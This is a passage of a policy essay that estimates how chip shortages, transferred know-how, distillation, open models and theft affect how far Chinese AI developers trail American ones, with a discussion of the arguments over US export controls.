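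If this is right, a developer short of chips gets less from the same methods. For example, if the benefit of the leader's methods rose with the 0.2 power of compute (a made-up figure), a tenfold gap in chips would become a 16-fold gap in effective compute. The delay caused by the developer's chip shortage would then rise from 11 months to 13, even if it had every file the leader has.

The experiments were small, however, and Epoch AI points out that the paper extends its results across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers had more chips every year, so they may have looked for methods that suited large amounts of compute. Companies short of chips have an incentive to look for methods that suit small amounts.

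### Experiments, agents and the leader's own gains

Developers also need chips to discover methods. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a developer with few chips could miss it. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale.

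This makes an experienced recruit more valuable than the formula suggests. A developer might spend three quarters of its compute on experiments and a quarter on the final training run. If a researcher from the leading lab told it which experiments to skip, it could cut experiments to half of its compute. The final run would then get twice as much compute, which is worth about 3 months when g is 12. Know-how can therefore reduce the delay from chips as well as the delay from methods.

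A follower that invents a better method does not necessarily catch up, because the leader can use the method too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of greater efficiency: an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each developer do more with the same budget. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Many more people could then train such a program, but those with $1,000 to spend could train a better one.

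In the formula, a published method that doubles everyone's A leaves r unchanged, so the follower stays just as far behind. A method the follower keeps secret saves it about 3 months, until the leader learns it or invents something similar. The follower can also catch up where extra performance stops being useful. For example, a company that reads handwritten postcodes gains little from a model that is right 99.9% of the time instead of 99.8%.

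AI agents now do part of the research at leading developers, and they need chips to run. A company with a tenth of a rival's chips can run roughly a tenth as many agents, if each agent needs the same computing power, so a chip shortage would also slow the growth of its know-how. If agents took over more of the research, human researchers would matter less, and so would the offices and job offers that companies use to recruit them.

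AI research agents could help a lagging developer because some of a leading lab's research skill would be in its agents' weights. Stealing those weights could replace skill that now moves only when a person changes jobs. The thief would still need chips to run the agents, and perhaps to use what they found. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better methods bring no further gain until a developer has enough training compute to use them. Epoch AI leans towards thinking that compute would be a serious bottleneck for automated research, but calls the evidence shaky.

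### What DeepSeek shows about efficiency

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that overcame a chip shortage with skill. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company and that money never had been.

Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because their models learned less from their data. The resulting fourfold gap in A equals a lag of nearly 7 months when g is 12, so by Liang's account know-how was a large part of the problem too.

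Six months later DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, and R1 scored 139.3. Grok 3, which the American company xAI released about a month later, scored 138.7. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute and Grok 3 about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly 90 times as many.

That comparison makes DeepSeek look better than it should. The tested version of Grok 3 appears not to have used extended reasoning, which usually raises scores, and xAI was an unusually heavy user of chips. The figures also leave out the experiments each company ran beforehand.

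DeepSeek looks much less exceptional in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much each developer got out of its compute, compared with small developers. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much as the small developers, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much.

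Microsoft's result probably reflects its small Phi models, which were trained largely on text generated by bigger models. The calculation does not count the compute used for those bigger models. DeepSeek's low figure is an average that includes its earlier, weaker models, so V3 and R1 may still have been unusually efficient.

The study's main finding is that compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the top models. Over the period, the compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. Methods mattered far more for smaller models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold.

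### How far behind Chinese models are

The newest measure, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the release of an open model's weights that matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap is smallest on the day a follower releases a model, which is also when headlines tend to appear.

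Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and about December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI later estimated that the best open models, many of them Chinese, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The US government's testing centre judged in April that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

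The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. A developer can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so Raschka's figure of 64 days may be too low.

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covers a Stanford University report that put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That figure is little help in estimating how long the remaining gap will take to close.

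If China's shortage of chips is severe, the formula predicts a longer gap than any of these. Cottier, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that an AI data centre Huawei built with its own chips has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. A developer with a fourteenth of the leader's chips and equally good methods would be about 13 months behind when g is 12, or nearly 9 months behind if methods improve tenfold a year. A lag of 64 days implies that effective compute differs by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.

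Several things could explain the mismatch. Chinese developers have trained models on rented and stockpiled Nvidia chips, so they are not limited to Huawei's data centre. They may devote a larger share of their chips to one training run, while American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. Some have probably trained their models on American models' answers. Raschka also notes that American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. In that case, the gap between the best models in each country is longer than public tests can show.

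The gap in test results reflects chips, methods, copying and release dates together, and nobody outside the companies can reliably separate their effects. Hiring and other routes for know-how therefore shouldn't get all the credit.

### Routes that would remain

Even if governments closed every foreign lab, stopped researchers from changing countries and banned all deals, Chinese developers could still read papers, download open models, train on the outputs of American models and receive stolen files.

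Chinese developers would learn written methods from papers, but little about the leading companies' recent work. They would also keep whatever they discovered themselves and shared with each other.

Open models give developers who are trying to catch up the weights and often a technical report. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, writes in *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* that many early Chinese language models built on Llama, Meta's open model family. It judged that losing access to open software and foreign research would hurt Chinese AI much more than losing foreign money.

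By December 2026, open-weight models were transferring more know-how from China to the United States than the other way. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro and was 177 days behind the closed frontier (Raschka's figure). A leading Chinese developer would learn relatively little from Ergo's weights, while an American startup that wanted the strongest open model had to download a Chinese one.

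Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can save a great deal of compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability and took about 3% of the compute to train. But Epoch AI notes that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper without giving a developer access to higher ones. The student model learns to do what its teacher already does, so a company that relied on distillation alone would stay behind the model it copied.

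US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models in this way. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts did not think this alone explained the companies' progress, and also credited their efficiency. American developers can block suspicious accounts, but a customer who spreads questions over thousands of accounts is hard to spot.

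Theft could provide all the written know-how and the model weights at once. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, considers espionage an important tool of Chinese policy but warns against attributing all of China's progress to it. If lawful routes closed, stolen files would become more valuable, and a government might try harder to get them.

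The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much closing the lawful routes would delay a chip-poor developer. Suppose the developer's methods would be 12 months old instead of 8 if it had to rely on the remaining routes. This would add about 2 months to its delay if A grows at the threefold rate and 2.5 months at the tenfold rate. Widening the chip gap from tenfold to twentyfold would add 3.3 months at the threefold rate and 2.3 at the tenfold rate. The growth of A therefore determines which measure would slow a rival more, and it is the number researchers know least about.

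### The case that chip controls hold

In a January 2025 essay, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that better methods would not reduce demand for chips. He said DeepSeek's low costs were in line with the usual fall in the cost of reaching a given level of ability. He expected companies to spend the savings from better methods on training stronger models, so the country with more chips would stay ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits if they have fewer chips, but that does not make his argument wrong.

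Mertens and colleagues provide the best evidence that know-how cannot fully make up for a shortage of chips. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute, and that developers without such access will probably fall behind at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute may also slow the discovery of better methods. If so, know-how from abroad would help a Chinese developer learn what the leader knew last year but would not let it keep pace.

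The shortage appears to be hurting Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures. The Institute for Progress expects China's available compute to less than double between 2026 and the end of 2027, while spending at the leading American developers grows three- or fourfold a year. If the chip gap doubled, a Chinese developer's delay would grow by about 3 months when g is 12.

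The main reply is that a lead at the frontier may be the wrong goal. A government that fears a particular AI ability, such as finding software flaws, cares about when a rival reaches it. Because of the access effect, the rival will need fewer chips each year to reach that ability. Chip controls can delay that moment but cannot prevent it, and the delay is useful only if the government uses the time.

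### The case that they fail

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had halved Nvidia's share of the Chinese market without stopping Chinese AI. Huang has an interest in selling chips to China, but later events supported his view. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and it cost 40% less. Axios suggested that the American lead had collapsed far faster than policymakers expected.

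Kimi K3's success is weaker evidence than it first appears that know-how can make up for a shortage of chips. If Moonshot trained the model on Nvidia chips rented abroad, its success shows that the export controls had a gap, not that chips don't matter. Users also vote partly for a pleasant style, so a model can win their votes without matching its rivals on difficult work.

Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls. A gap of two to seven months looks small, but with unlimited Nvidia chips they might have had no gap, or a lead. Liang's complaint about the bans suggests that DeepSeek, at least, would have done more with more chips. The new limits on renting offer a better test. If Chinese models stay the same distance from the frontier through 2027 with much less rented compute, Huang's view will be harder to dismiss.

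### The case that they speed up Chinese self-reliance

A third view is that the controls slow China now but will leave it stronger later. MERICS writes that US policy turned China's old goal of self-reliance into a necessity. Partly in response to the controls, Chinese authorities began linking data centres across the country so that developers could share scarce chips. One such network, led by the Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen with Huawei, combines different kinds of chips and supplies computing power like a public utility. The lab's machines helped Huawei train language models on its own Ascend processors. Recorded Future is almost certain that the controls led China's government to speed up its funding for chips and AI hardware.

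The controls also seem to have changed what Chinese companies try to build. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities have pushed developers towards kinds of progress other than matching the American frontier. A company that learns to serve customers cheaply on weak chips may keep that advantage even if it later gets better ones.

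More funding does not necessarily produce more chips, though. MERICS warned that rivalry between local governments could waste much of the money, and Recorded Future still saw a bottleneck in making advanced chips. Huawei would also need to increase its output faster than the leader, whose supply is growing too. If China started with a tenth of the leader's chips and its supply grew fivefold a year while the leader's grew fourfold, it would take China more than five years to reach a third of the leader's supply.

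Those who hold the self-reliance view can answer that five years is not long for an industrial policy, and that each year of controls guarantees Huawei the business of customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Beijing has now added to that protection by holding back imports of Nvidia chips that Washington had approved. If Beijing keeps doing so, lifting the controls would not end Chinese developers' shortage of the best chips.
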